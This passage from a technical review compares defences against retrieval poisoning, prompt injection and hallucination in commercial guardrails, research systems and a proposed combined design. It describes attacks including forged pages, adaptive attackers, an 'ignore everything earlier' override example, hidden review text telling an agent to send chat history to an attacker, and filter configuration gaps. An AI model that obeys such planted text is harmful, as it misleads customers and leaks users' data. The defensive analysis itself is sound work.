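| Adaptive | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Adaptive, planted documents placed first | 70% | 50% | 33% |

The structural filter provided most of the protection against the fixed attack, and adding the consistency layer made the results slightly worse because it removed some genuine passages. Against an adaptive attacker, the structural filter removed almost nothing, but the consistency layer cut attack success from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. Unlike TriShieldRAG, TRIS therefore kept some protection when one layer failed, probably because its consistency layer checks documents one at a time and uses information that the attacker can't change.

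The last row is a deliberately harsh test with only 30 questions. In all these adaptive tests, the attacker knew the general design but not its settings. Bin Munir and colleagues leave better-informed attackers to future work.

They also tested whether the clustering layer would be harder to fool if it used a different embedding model from the search. They had expected it to be, but attack success was 32% with a different model and 33% with the same one. As with TriShieldRAG's vote, using a different model was not enough to make a check independent.

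A question takes about 0.35 seconds in total when only the other two layers run, and the consistency layer adds 16 to 19 seconds. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest using it only when the other two disagree. This would save time, but a forged page that got past both might never trigger the consistency check.

TRIS also needs enough documents to cluster reliably. With only five, attack success rose to between 85% and 93%. With ten or more, it stayed at 3% to 4% against the fixed attack.

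In Bin Munir and colleagues' main comparison, TRIS answered 58% of HotpotQA questions correctly and RobustRAG answered 5%. When they tried other cut-offs for RobustRAG on 30 questions, the best one gave 67% correct answers and a 3% attack success rate, both better than TRIS. RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question in that test, so the stronger argument for TRIS is its speed against simple attacks.

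### When genuine documents are outnumbered

Counting answers can't identify the truth if most of the documents are false. RobustRAG's guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a filter that removes documents whose internal representations look unusual, also assumes that most of the documents are genuine. It reports low attack success even against attackers who know the whole system, but not against attackers who can query the model that produces those representations.

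This assumption is reasonable for a web search about a famous event, where hundreds of independent pages give the right answer. It is much weaker for a shop, which may have only one page that states its returns policy, so a forger who adds two pages would have a majority.

The shop has an advantage over a search engine because it knows which page is the real policy. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses this kind of information by considering each document's rank or reliability when it chooses which ones to use. TriShieldRAG's ranking also favours trusted sources. A page with the highest source rating always scores at least 0.45, so the ranking never drops it. But the models would still read the real policy alongside the two forgeries, and could follow the forgeries instead.

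A stricter rule would be safer for questions about money. The assistant could answer refund questions only from a short list of pages that a few named employees maintain. The forged pages would then have no influence, however many there were. The shop would have to keep the list up to date and recognise refund questions reliably, and it would still need other checks for the thousands of pages that nobody has time to review.

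## Guardrail products that offer both kinds of check

Instead of building checks from research papers, organisations can rent guardrails, which are checks that run around a model, from cloud companies, or download toolkits and classifiers from other makers. Most of these products concentrate on attacks. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products, and only two of its short descriptions mention hallucinations. This slightly understates the number of products that offer both kinds of check, because the descriptions omit some features, such as the fact checks in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

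The table covers five products that address both problems, along with LlamaFirewall, a toolkit from Meta that checks agents for attacks but doesn't check facts.

| Product | Text checked for attacks | Answers compared with | Output | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Text the operator marks for checking | Supplied documents, or rules in formal logic | Scores, or a logical verdict | Blocks or only reports |
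| Azure AI Content Safety | User messages, documents, some tool results | Supplied documents | Labels, corrected text | Operator's software decides |
| NeMo Guardrails | Whatever the operator's rules cover | Retrieved passages, or more answers from the model | Depends on the rule | Operator's rule decides |
| OpenAI Guardrails | User messages and tool calls | A document store the operator chooses | Flag and confidence score | Stops the request |
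| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Prompts | Supplied documents | Yes-or-no label | Operator's software decides |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | User messages, tool results, the agent's reasoning | Nothing | Flag | Drops the text or stops the agent |

All five products that offer both checks run them separately. An operator who wants a suspicious document to count for less in the fact check, as the Tampere agent's trust score is meant to ensure, has to program the connection between the two checks.

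### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for renting models, but its guardrails also work with models hosted elsewhere. Their attack filter checks for jailbreaks, injections and, in its Standard version, attempts to extract the system prompt. In an example from AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a bank customer tells the assistant to ignore everything earlier, act as a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The operator sets the filter's strength to low, medium or high and chooses whether it blocks a flagged message or only reports it.

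The fact-consistency check needs a source, the customer's question and the model's answer. It scores the answer for grounding (whether the source supports it) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). If either score is below the operator's cut-off, the guardrail can replace the answer with a standard message. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a bank whose source lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. An answer that calls 23.99% the card's transaction charge is relevant but not grounded.

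The cut-off can be anything from 0 to 0.99, and AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational answers in the Standard version. The older Classic version, which is still the default, lowers the grounding score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so a chatty but accurate assistant could fail often. The same answer can score differently in the two versions, so an operator who switches has to retest the cut-offs. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives similar advice about decision models, a new type of fast, cheap classifier whose users often keep the default cut-off of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

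On Monday the search found only the page about delivery times, so "60 days" should get a low grounding score, and the customer would see the shop's standard message. On Tuesday the forged page supported the answer, so the check would probably pass it. If the search found both the forged policy and the real one, Bedrock would combine them and check the answer against the whole text, so the shop couldn't tell from the grounding score which page had supported the answer.

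Using the two checks together can leave a gap. When an operator labels a retrieved page as a grounding source, AWS excludes it from every other check, including the one for prompt attacks, so an instruction planted in the page would reach the model without inspection. To avoid this, the operator has to also label the page as content to guard. A developer who adds the grounding check could easily miss the need for this second label.

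For some ways of calling a model, the attack filter works only if the operator also marks the user's text. The other filters process the whole prompt if it has no marks. Once an operator adds marks, Bedrock skips everything outside them. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends this for material the operator considers safe, such as knowledge bases. The shop would have considered its document store safe until Tuesday. The same guide forbids placing one mark inside another, but the grounding guide tells operators to do so to get a page checked twice. The shop should test its setup with a harmless planted instruction before relying on it.

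In June 2026, Amazon added an API to Bedrock Guardrails that can run individual checks at any step of an agent's work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the API returns scores, and the operator's software decides how to act on them. It checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information but not grounding, so if an agent relies on it alone, its factual claims go unchecked.

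### Automated Reasoning checks

Bedrock's other factual check compares an answer with rules instead of retrieved text. The operator uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a rule about parental leave:

isFullTime ∧ (tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

One rule, for example, might be that anyone who works full-time and has been employed for more than 12 months is eligible. Before using the rules, the operator gets a report that links each rule to statements in the document. The report also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it. The operator then tests the rules on sample questions and saves a numbered version that nobody can edit.

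Suppose an employee who works full-time and joined 18 months ago asks whether they can take parental leave, and the model answers yes. Several language models separately translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The employee's statements become premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18), and the answer becomes a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If the score is too low, the system reports that the text is ambiguous.

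A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the claim. The claim C is proved if the rules R and the premises P can't both hold while C is false, and disproved if they can't both hold while C is true. Here the claim is valid.

The shop could do the same with its returns policy. It might have one rule that accepts returns up to 30 days after purchase and another that refuses later ones.

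| Result | Logical meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | R and P prove C | "You can return it", for a kettle bought 20 days ago |
| Invalid | R and P disprove C | "You can return it", for a kettle bought 45 days ago |
| Satisfiable | R and P leave C open | "You can return it", with no purchase date |
| Impossible | R and P contradict each other or themselves | The customer gives two different purchase dates |
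| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | The customer bought it "about a month ago" |

The system can also report that the text is too complex or that it could not translate part of the text. If an answer contains several claims, the worst result among them becomes the result for the whole answer.

This check could catch Tuesday's forgery. If the customer bought her kettle 45 days ago and the assistant tells her she is within the 60-day limit, the answer contradicts the stored rule, whatever the retrieved page says. The check works because the saved rules are a trusted copy of the policy, kept separate from the document store that the forger can edit, like the short list of pages that a few employees maintain. The check would fail if somebody updated the rules from the forged page.

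The rules also need to cover both sides of a limit. If the shop wrote only that it accepts returns within 30 days, the wrong answer about the 45-day-old kettle would be satisfiable instead of invalid, because no rule would exclude later returns. Similarly, the parental leave rule can't disprove an answer that someone who has worked for six months is entitled to leave. AWS gives the option of sending a satisfiable answer with a warning that it may be incomplete, but in these cases the answer would be wrong.

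Translation is the other weak point. The solver's verdict is mathematically sound, but only for the statements it receives. AWS warns that with a vague description such as "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years into 24 months. If they recorded 2 instead, the solver could no longer prove a correct answer about parental leave. The models can all agree and still make this error, since a bad description can mislead them all in the same way.

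A valid result also covers only what the variables can express. In one of AWS's examples, a student with a fake doctor's note might get a valid result for handing in homework late, because the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The system would probably list the note as untranslated, so the operator's software has to read those warnings as well as the verdict. A customer who lies about when she bought the kettle can also get a valid result.

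AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the checks do not protect against prompt injection and recommends running the attack filter alongside them. The checks work only in US English and on complete answers, and they never block anything. A source document can have up to 50,000 characters, but the operator can split a longer one and merge the parts.

To correct an invalid answer, the software sends the model the failed claim and the rules it broke, then checks the new answer. AWS recommends repeating this until the answer is valid or the software reaches a retry limit. The model has a better basis for rewriting than it does in PromptGuard because it receives the correct rule. The forged page may still be in the prompt, but the solver would catch the mistake if the model repeated it.

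AWS advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%" for these checks, which is its own figure for the best case. A shop should expect lower accuracy until it has tested its own rules with the words its customers use. The method suits only facts that can be written as rules, so it would help with refund periods and delivery charges but not with whether a kettle is easy to clean.

### Azure's correction feature

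Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has separate services for detecting prompt injection and hallucinations. Prompt Shields checks user messages and documents for attacks, and a preview version can also scan the results of some tools that agents use, according to Agent Security Index. Prompt Shields checks documents separately from user messages, so an operator can discard a flagged document and still answer the question. Groundedness detection compares an answer with sources that the operator supplies and marks the unsupported parts.

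In September 2024, Microsoft introduced a preview feature that also corrects unsupported text. The operator turns correction on and connects a language model. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the service sends it and the sources to that model. If nothing in the sources relates to the sentence, the model may delete it. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentence to match the sources, and the service returns the corrected text.

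Suppose the assistant tells the customer that she has 60 days to get a refund and that delivery takes three days, and the sources include both the real 30-day policy and the delivery times. The detector should mark only the refund claim, and the model should change 60 to 30. If the sources contain only the delivery page, as on Monday, the model may delete the refund period and leave the customer with a true but incomplete answer. The shop would do better to check whether the corrected text still answers her question and search again if it doesn't.

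Correction doesn't help on Tuesday because the forged page supports the answer. Like other rewriting systems, it could replace a correct answer of 30 days with the forged figure. Prompt Shields wouldn't prevent this because the forged policy contains no instructions. When Prompt Shields does flag a page, the shop's software has to remove that page from both the prompt and the grounding sources, or the correction step will still use it.

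### Toolkits and models to run yourself

NeMo Guardrails is open-source software for writing rules about what goes into and comes out of a model. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, sets it up as a proxy, a program that inspects requests passing from an agent to its model, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. Geada (2026), in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, covers how to test rules against prompt injection on a local computer before deploying them.

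The fact check in NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages support the answer. A separate hallucination check sends the main model the same question again and compares the answers for disagreement, an idea similar to semantic entropy. The operator chooses the models for these checks, so two companies using the toolkit can get very different accuracy.

This flexibility makes it easier to link the checks. For example, the shop could write a rule that removes a page from the evidence if an attack classifier flags it. A simple proxy makes this harder, because the instructions, the question and the retrieved pages may reach it as one block of text. The shop's software would need to mark which part came from which page.

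OpenAI released Guardrails, another open-source toolkit, in October 2025. One check looks for jailbreaks in the user's message. Another compares an agent's tool calls with what the user asked for, so a refund request would look suspicious if the user had only asked about a kettle. The hallucination check uses a language model to compare the answer with documents the operator has uploaded to a searchable store. Each check returns a confidence score, and the toolkit stops the request if the score exceeds the operator's cut-off.

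For the shop, the choice of store matters more than the choice of cut-off, because the check can catch the forgery only if its store is separate from the one the assistant searches. The toolkit doesn't require a separate store, but one is easy to set up for a subject as narrow as refunds.

IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of models rather than a toolkit. The same model can check for jailbreak attempts in a prompt, unsupported claims in a RAG answer or mistakes in an agent's use of tools, but each check needs a separate run. One download therefore covers both problems, but neither check uses the other's result. An operator can run the models on its own machines, which keeps customers' messages private but requires suitable hardware.

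### LlamaFirewall and the agent's goal

LlamaFirewall also combines several checks, but all of them concern security. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes how the system would protect an AI agent that plans holidays. An attacker hides text on a review site, telling the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, scans the page and drops it if it detects the attack. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the attack, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has stopped planning a trip and started collecting private data, and halt the agent before it sends the data.

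AlignmentCheck is a larger language model that reads the agent's reasoning and compares it with the user's goal. It doesn't have to recognise the attacker's words, so it can catch attacks that look nothing like known ones. But it depends on the reasoning being visible and reflecting how the agent actually chooses its actions. Meta described it as experimental.

Neither tool would help the online shop with its refund period. On both days, the assistant's reasoning stays on the goal of answering the customer's question, which can happen even when its facts are wrong.

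The toolkit's third tool, CodeShield, is more like a fact check than the other two because it compares code with fixed rules about known security flaws. In another of Meta's examples, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post that wasn't written as an attack. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent tries again until it passes. The check would work just as well if somebody had planted the post, because its rules don't come from anything the agent reads. Automated Reasoning checks have the same advantage.

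In Meta's own tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in English at a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. A version about a quarter of the size caught 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%. Yet the first Prompt Guard had a slightly higher AUC than the larger new version, 0.987 against 0.98. AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would block far too many customers, so models with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the cut-off an operator would use.

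### Accuracy in comparative tests

*AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, compares several of these models on about 18,000 prompts and conversations from ten public collections and on 4,326 simulated agent workflows. FPR in the table means false positive rate.

| Model | Public collections: recall | FPR | Agent workflows: recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
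| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 81% | 16% | 82% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 77% | 17% | 75% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 44% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 1% |

ServiceNow made AprielGuard, trained it on workflows and built the workflow test, so the last row probably overstates how well AprielGuard performs. The results for its rivals are more useful, since ServiceNow had no obvious reason to favour one of them over another. The smaller Granite model flagged a larger share of harmless workflows than of hostile ones, so its recall of 82% doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Prompt Guard 2 did only slightly better.

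Length may explain part of this. Prompt Guard 2 processes 512 tokens at a time, so ServiceNow split longer texts into overlapping chunks and used the highest score. Some workflows had up to 32,000 tokens, or at least 63 chunks. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole workflow would have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶³). A company that screens long documents this way should expect a false alarm rate far above Meta's 1%.

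Scores also varied greatly between collections. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B had an F1 of 0.90 on one set of 2,010 injection prompts and 0.32 on another of 116. Prakash and colleagues also tested their system on 116 prompts, probably the same ones, and its precision and recall give an F1 of 0.97. But they had trained it on data from the same collection, and models trained on other data did much worse.

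In these tests, the models caught fewer attacks when asked to reason before answering. Granite's recall fell from 81% to 69% on the public collections, and AprielGuard's fell from 91% to 84% on the workflows. Reasoning also takes longer, though it can still help staff who review the flagged messages.

All of these figures are for attacks or other adversarial prompts, and none measures whether an answer matches its sources. GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets, does not measure this either. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% on it, while the best rivals from Nvidia and Meta scored 82%. GuardBench tests the detection of harmful content, so these scores provide little evidence of how well the models detect hallucinations or prompt injection.

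There is even less independent evidence for hosted services. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* tests Amazon's and Microsoft's attack filters against simple, multi-turn and adaptive attacks. But GuardionAI ran the benchmark and ranks its own competing product first. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models.

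These products also do poorly at catching an agent's faulty function calls, in which it uses the wrong tool or gives a tool the wrong information. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai found that general-purpose judge models still had difficulty detecting these errors. If the shop let its assistant issue refunds, an ordinary check in its payment software, such as a limit on the amount, would be more dependable than a language model checking for mistakes.

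### Delay and cost

In Meta's measurements, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, and the smaller version took 19.3. Five retrieved pages of 1,000 characters each come to about 1,250 tokens, which fit in three 512-token chunks. The larger version would need under 0.3 seconds even if it processed the chunks one after another, a delay a customer would hardly notice.

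Factual checks cause more delay because they have to wait for an answer. AWS warns that Automated Reasoning takes longer as a policy gains variables, and each rewrite adds another model call and another check. Bedrock's relevance check can run while the answer streams to the customer, but it may mark the answer as irrelevant only after the customer has read it all.

Amazon charges for its checks by the text unit (up to 1,000 characters). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists prices per 1,000 units of $0.15 for the content filters (including the attack filter), $0.10 for grounding checks and $0.17 for each Automated Reasoning policy. Amazon bills a grounding check on the combined text of the source, question and answer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, so a long source raises the price even when the answer is short.

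Suppose a typical question to the shop has 100 characters, the five pages have 5,000 and the answer has 300. If the attack filter reads the question and the pages, the costs for 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Check | Text units per question | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters, including attacks | 6 | $0.90 |
| Grounding | 6 | $0.60 |
| Automated Reasoning, one policy | 1 | $0.17 |
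| Total | 13 | $1.67 |

The June 2026 service charges $0.08 per 1,000 units for the attack check alone, which would lower the first figure to $0.48. The shop could save more by running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard on Bedrock, which would cost about $0.22 per 1,000 questions at the listed prices, including 1,000 tokens of written policy and 300 tokens of reasoning per question. But that model caught only 44% of attacks in ServiceNow's tests, and saving less than a dollar per 1,000 questions matters little compared with the cost of one successful attack.

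At these prices, false alarms will probably cost the shop more than the checks do. With a 12% false positive rate, Granite Guardian would flag about 120 of every 1,000 harmless questions. The rate should be lower for questions about kettles than for the difficult prompts in the test collections, but even at 1%, ten customers would need another way to get an answer. If an employee spent five minutes on each, that would be 50 minutes of work for every $1.67 of checks.

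## What the systems share, where they differ and how a combined design would perform

Guardrail products mostly leave operators to decide how to combine the checks, while the research teams each chose a different way to do it. The table compares their systems with Amazon's product. The research results come from Alzahrani, Abouzaid and colleagues, Giri and colleagues, Mohanty and colleagues and the two studies of reviewer chains.

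| System | Inspects | Signal | After a flag | Main result and its baseline | Test size | Adaptive attacker | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | User's message, draft answer | Attack phrases, classifier, critic model | Blocks or rewrites | Attack success 4.5%, against 28.1% undefended | Not given | No | 7.2% |
| Reviewer chain for hallucination | Draft answer | Reviewers' judgement | Rewrites | Score −0.131, against 0.0008 for a deliberately weak first answer | 310 prompts | No attacks | Two model calls |
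| Reviewer chain for injection | Draft answer | Reviewers' judgement | Rewrites | Score −0.093, against −0.051 for a deliberately weak first answer | 500 attacks | No | Two model calls |
| Southampton hybrid, routing version | Question, model's internal state | Entropy, reported certainty, geometry | Declines | Misses 9.6% of injections and refuses about 21% of harmless prompts, against 59.2% and under 1% for a dedicated filter | 10,296 prompts | No | Not given |
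| Tampere agent | Retrieved documents, answer | Entailment, agreement, signs of poisoning | Warns | Accuracy 91%, against 85% for trusting everything | 100 samples, 15 poisoned | No | 14.7 seconds |
| TriShieldRAG | Documents, three models' answers | Attack patterns, trust in sources, agreement | Drops documents and votes again | Attack success 62%, against 56% undefended | 100 questions | Yes | Up to five model calls |
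| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Marked text, answer | Attack and grounding scores, formal logic | Blocks or reports | Up to 99% accuracy for the logic check, with no baseline | Not given | Only in a competitor's test | Grows with the policy |

TriShieldRAG is the only research system that was tested against an adaptive attacker, and the only one that did worse than its baseline. The others may have a similar weakness that their tests were not hard enough to expose.

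### Why the accuracy figures cannot be ranked

The main results measure different things. PromptGuard's 4.5% is a share of attacks, the Tampere agent's 91% is a share of all samples, and the reviewer chains' scores depend heavily on an answer's wording. The Southampton group's main accuracy figure leaves out every question the system refused to answer.

Even two accuracy figures are comparable only if both tests contain the same share of bad items. The next table shows results for a hypothetical checker that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, with only the share of bad answers varying.

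| Bad answers in the test | Checker's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 15% | 92.8% | 85% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The checker's accuracy rises while its advantage over doing nothing disappears, so the Tampere agent's 91% isn't better than the 87.2% that PromptGuard's critic scored on TruthfulQA. The critic's precision and recall imply that about half of the answers in its test were bad, so doing nothing would have scored about 50%. The critic beat that baseline by about 37 points, while the agent beat its own do-nothing baseline by 6.

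Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts more than 90 papers by their definitions. HaDeMiF counts any factual error, a detector called INSIDE counts only confident ones, and Coarse-to-Fine Highlighting counts unfaithful answers. If the shop's assistant replied "It may be 60 days, but I'm not sure", the reply would be a hallucination under HaDeMiF's definition but probably not under INSIDE's. Only 41 of the papers tested how results vary with the prompt.

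Attacks differ just as much. Undefended attack success was 28.1% in Alzahrani's test and 79% in the fixed attack used to test TriShieldRAG, so the two defences started from different baselines. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. For example, the Southampton hybrid and the dedicated filter were tested on the same prompts, so the trade-off between them is probably real even if the exact percentages would change in other tests.

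### The case for one shared defence

A model can depart from the operator's task by making something up or by obeying planted text, so one check may catch both. The best evidence for this is PromptGuard's critic, which used the same model and instructions for both problems and had a precision of 0.88 on indirect suggestions and 0.87 on hallucinated answers. The Southampton hybrid also flagged about 90% of injections without training on them. Abouzaid and colleagues had expected a combination to help, because methods with different origins probably make different mistakes.

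Neither result is conclusive, because the critic's recall figures are missing and the hybrid refuses many harmless prompts. A signal that reacts to anything unusual will detect both hallucinations and prompt injection, but it will also flag unusual questions from customers.

The practical arguments for sharing are stronger. Every answer passes through one point just before the customer sees it, and making a single decision there prevents the checks from conflicting. Otherwise, an attack filter might remove a page from the prompt while the fact check still uses that page as evidence.

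A single log also helps staff tell the two problems apart. If it lists the retrieved pages next to each answer, an employee investigating the "60 days" complaints can see that no page contained that figure on Monday and that a new page did on Tuesday. The log is most useful if it also records the reason for each decision, which is difficult for the Southampton hybrid. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that its network is a black box and may not suit uses that require an explanation.

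### The case for two

Pesaranghader and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that different causes of hallucination need different remedies. For example, when a model's facts are outdated, retrieval fixes the problem more efficiently than retraining. Forgeries strengthen the case for matching the remedy to the cause, since searching again could help with a hallucination but probably not with a forgery.

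The Tampere agent provides the most direct evidence for separate checks, because its entailment check caught none of the poisoned samples and its poison detector alone had a higher F1 than the combined score did.

The two problems also need different cut-offs. Suppose a check gives a probability p that an item is bad, missing a bad item costs L, and a false alarm costs c. Flagging the item is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)c, which means

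p > c / (c + L)

A single cut-off on a combined score can't suit both wrong answers and attacks, because they cost different amounts. If a false alarm costs the shop $2 and a wrong refund period costs it $10 on average, the shop should flag any answer with more than a 17% chance of being wrong. If the assistant can issue refunds and a successful injection costs $500, the shop should flag any message with more than a 0.4% chance of being an attack.

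Finally, only prompt injection involves an attacker, so the system has to be more careful about what it reveals when it blocks an injection. It can tell a customer that it found no source, and she can then look for the returns page herself. But if it tells an attacker which phrase triggered the filter, the attacker can remove that phrase.

On balance, the evidence favours detecting hallucinations and prompt injection separately, with a shared log and a shared decision. The common signals seem real, but they are too weak to replace a dedicated check for either. Most of the good arguments for sharing concern what the system does after detection.

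### A combined design

The parts of such a design come from different systems, so their separate results can't show how well the whole would work.

A combined design would begin by recording where each piece of text came from, such as a customer, an employee or an outside website. Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding software must do so. The record should depend on the account that uploaded a page, because a forger can write anything on the page.

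Hiriyanna and Zhao (2025), in *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications*, also recommend cryptographic signatures for documents. A signature lets the system detect any change made to a page since an employee approved it, even to one digit. It doesn't prove that the page was correct when the employee approved it.

The system then screens the text for instructions, starting with the checks that need the least computation. In one of Alzahrani's tests, pattern rules accounted for 62% of the filter's detections and reduced the classifier's load by 45%. The shop can screen its own pages when employees upload them, so a false alarm delays the update instead of a customer's answer. It has to screen customers' messages and outside web pages as they arrive.

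The model that writes the answer should not read untrusted documents directly. Mohanty and colleagues describe Cordon-MAS, a system that divides the work among several models. One turns each document into structured records of its claims, another checks the claims against one another, and the answering model receives only the verified claims. For a manufacturer's page about a kettle, a record might contain the product's name, its capacity and the source. An instruction to issue a refund doesn't belong in any of those fields. Only the comparison between sources could catch a false capacity, because it fits the record's format. Cordon-MAS needs three or four model calls in a row, a good reason to use it only for outside text.

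When answering refund questions, the model should read only the short list of pages that a few named employees maintain. No model that reads outside text should be able to issue refunds or send messages.

Before the customer sees the answer, the system checks its claims against trusted sources, which may differ from the pages the model read. Numbers need a separate check. RAGShield, another system that Mohanty and colleagues describe, guards against an insider who changes one figure in a genuine document, for example a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings of the two versions have a similarity above 0.999, so RAGShield extracts the numbers and compares them with a register drawn from several sources and with a calendar of legitimate updates. The shop could keep a one-page table of refund periods and delivery charges for the same purpose. Changing the refund period from 30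 days to 60 would then raise an alarm unless the shop had planned it.

What happens next should depend on what the checks found.

| Finding | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports the claim | The search missed a page | Search once more, then decline |
| The answer contradicts a trusted source, but the retrieved pages do not | The model made a mistake | Rewrite from the trusted source |
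| A retrieved page contradicts a trusted source | The page is forged or out of date | Remove it, answer from the trusted source, alert an employee |
| A retrieved page contains instructions to the model | Indirect injection | Remove it, answer from the other pages, alert an employee |
| The customer's message contains an attack | Direct injection | Decline |
| Two trusted sources disagree | Someone updated only one of them | Pass the question to an employee |

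Some systems store answers for reuse, and Mohanty and colleagues warn that a poisoned answer can remain in this cache after staff remove the forged page. The log should link every answer to the pages it drew on, so that staff can delete stored copies and contact customers who received the wrong information.

Staff can also use the log to test the system's confidence scores. Pesaranghader and Li recommend a measure called expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

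ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and n is the total. Suppose staff review 1,000 answers. In a group of 800, the average confidence is 0.90 and 85% are correct. In the other 200, the average confidence is 0.60 and 50% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. The ECE describes a whole batch, so it can't identify individual wrong answers. But a rise from one month to the next would be a good reason to reset the cut-offs.

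### A blueprint from financial services

Hiriyanna and Zhao published their architecture in the journal *Computers* in August 2025 as a tutorial for high-stakes uses such as finance. It has three layers, which the article describes in two ways. The abstract lists input control, answers grounded in evidence, and response verification, while the body lists prompt design, retrieval, and fine-tuning. The steps listed for the software follow the body's version and include no check of the finished answer.

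The software assigns each question to a category by its keywords and retrieves up to five passages. It then calculates a confidence score from how closely the passages match the question, giving the most weight to the best match. The model answers if the score reaches the cut-off; otherwise, the question goes to a person. The cut-offs are 0.75 for general questions, 0.80 for financial ones and 0.85 for compliance.

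This score measures whether the search found something relevant, so the system would be more useful on Monday than on Tuesday. On Monday, the page about delivery times might match the kettle question poorly enough for an employee to take over. On Tuesday, the forged policy would match it well and raise the score. The keywords could also cause similar questions to need different scores. "How long do I have to return a kettle?" contains none of them and would need 0.75, but "What is your returns policy?" contains "policy" and would need 0.85.

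According to the abstract, the article offers lessons from early pilots in financial services, but it gives no measurements from any pilot. Its results come from a bench test with 100 questions and eight documents.

| Questions | Number | GPT-4 alone | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 40 | 33% | 100% |
| Edge cases | 30 | 67% | 83% |
| General knowledge | 30 | 78% | 85% |
| All | 100 | 59% | 89% |

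Most of the gain comes from the financial questions, where the framework could look up the answers. In one example, GPT-4 confused a fund in the documents with George Soros's Quantum Fund. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4 with the same eight documents. The totals also don't quite match the row averages, which are about 57% and 90%.

Hiriyanna and Zhao report three hallucinations from GPT-4 and none from the framework, which they describe as complete prevention. But a system with a true hallucination rate of nearly 4% could produce none in 100 questions. The framework passed 12 questions to a person, and the article describes all 12 referrals as appropriate. One of these questions, about a fund that doesn't exist, scored 0.772, which was just below the cut-off for financial questions but high enough for a general question to be answered.

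Software did all the grading, and the test included no attacks. The article's security advice, such as signing documents, minimizing privileges and keeping detailed logs, is sensible but untested. The blueprint is therefore more useful as a list of parts than as evidence that they work together.

### A day with 100,000 requests

To illustrate how a combined design would perform in daily use, suppose a large shop's assistant receives 100,000 requests in a day. An injection appears in 100 of them, and the model would give unsupported answers to 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the input filter and the fact check both process all 100,000.

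| | Input filter | Fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 100 | 5,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% |
| Correct flags | 90 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 4,750 |
| Missed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 45.7% |

The filter has better recall and a lower false positive rate than the fact check, but only about one in 23 of its alarms is genuine because injections are much rarer than unsupported answers. If each false alarm took an employee five minutes to review, the shop would need more than 20 full-time staff to review them all.

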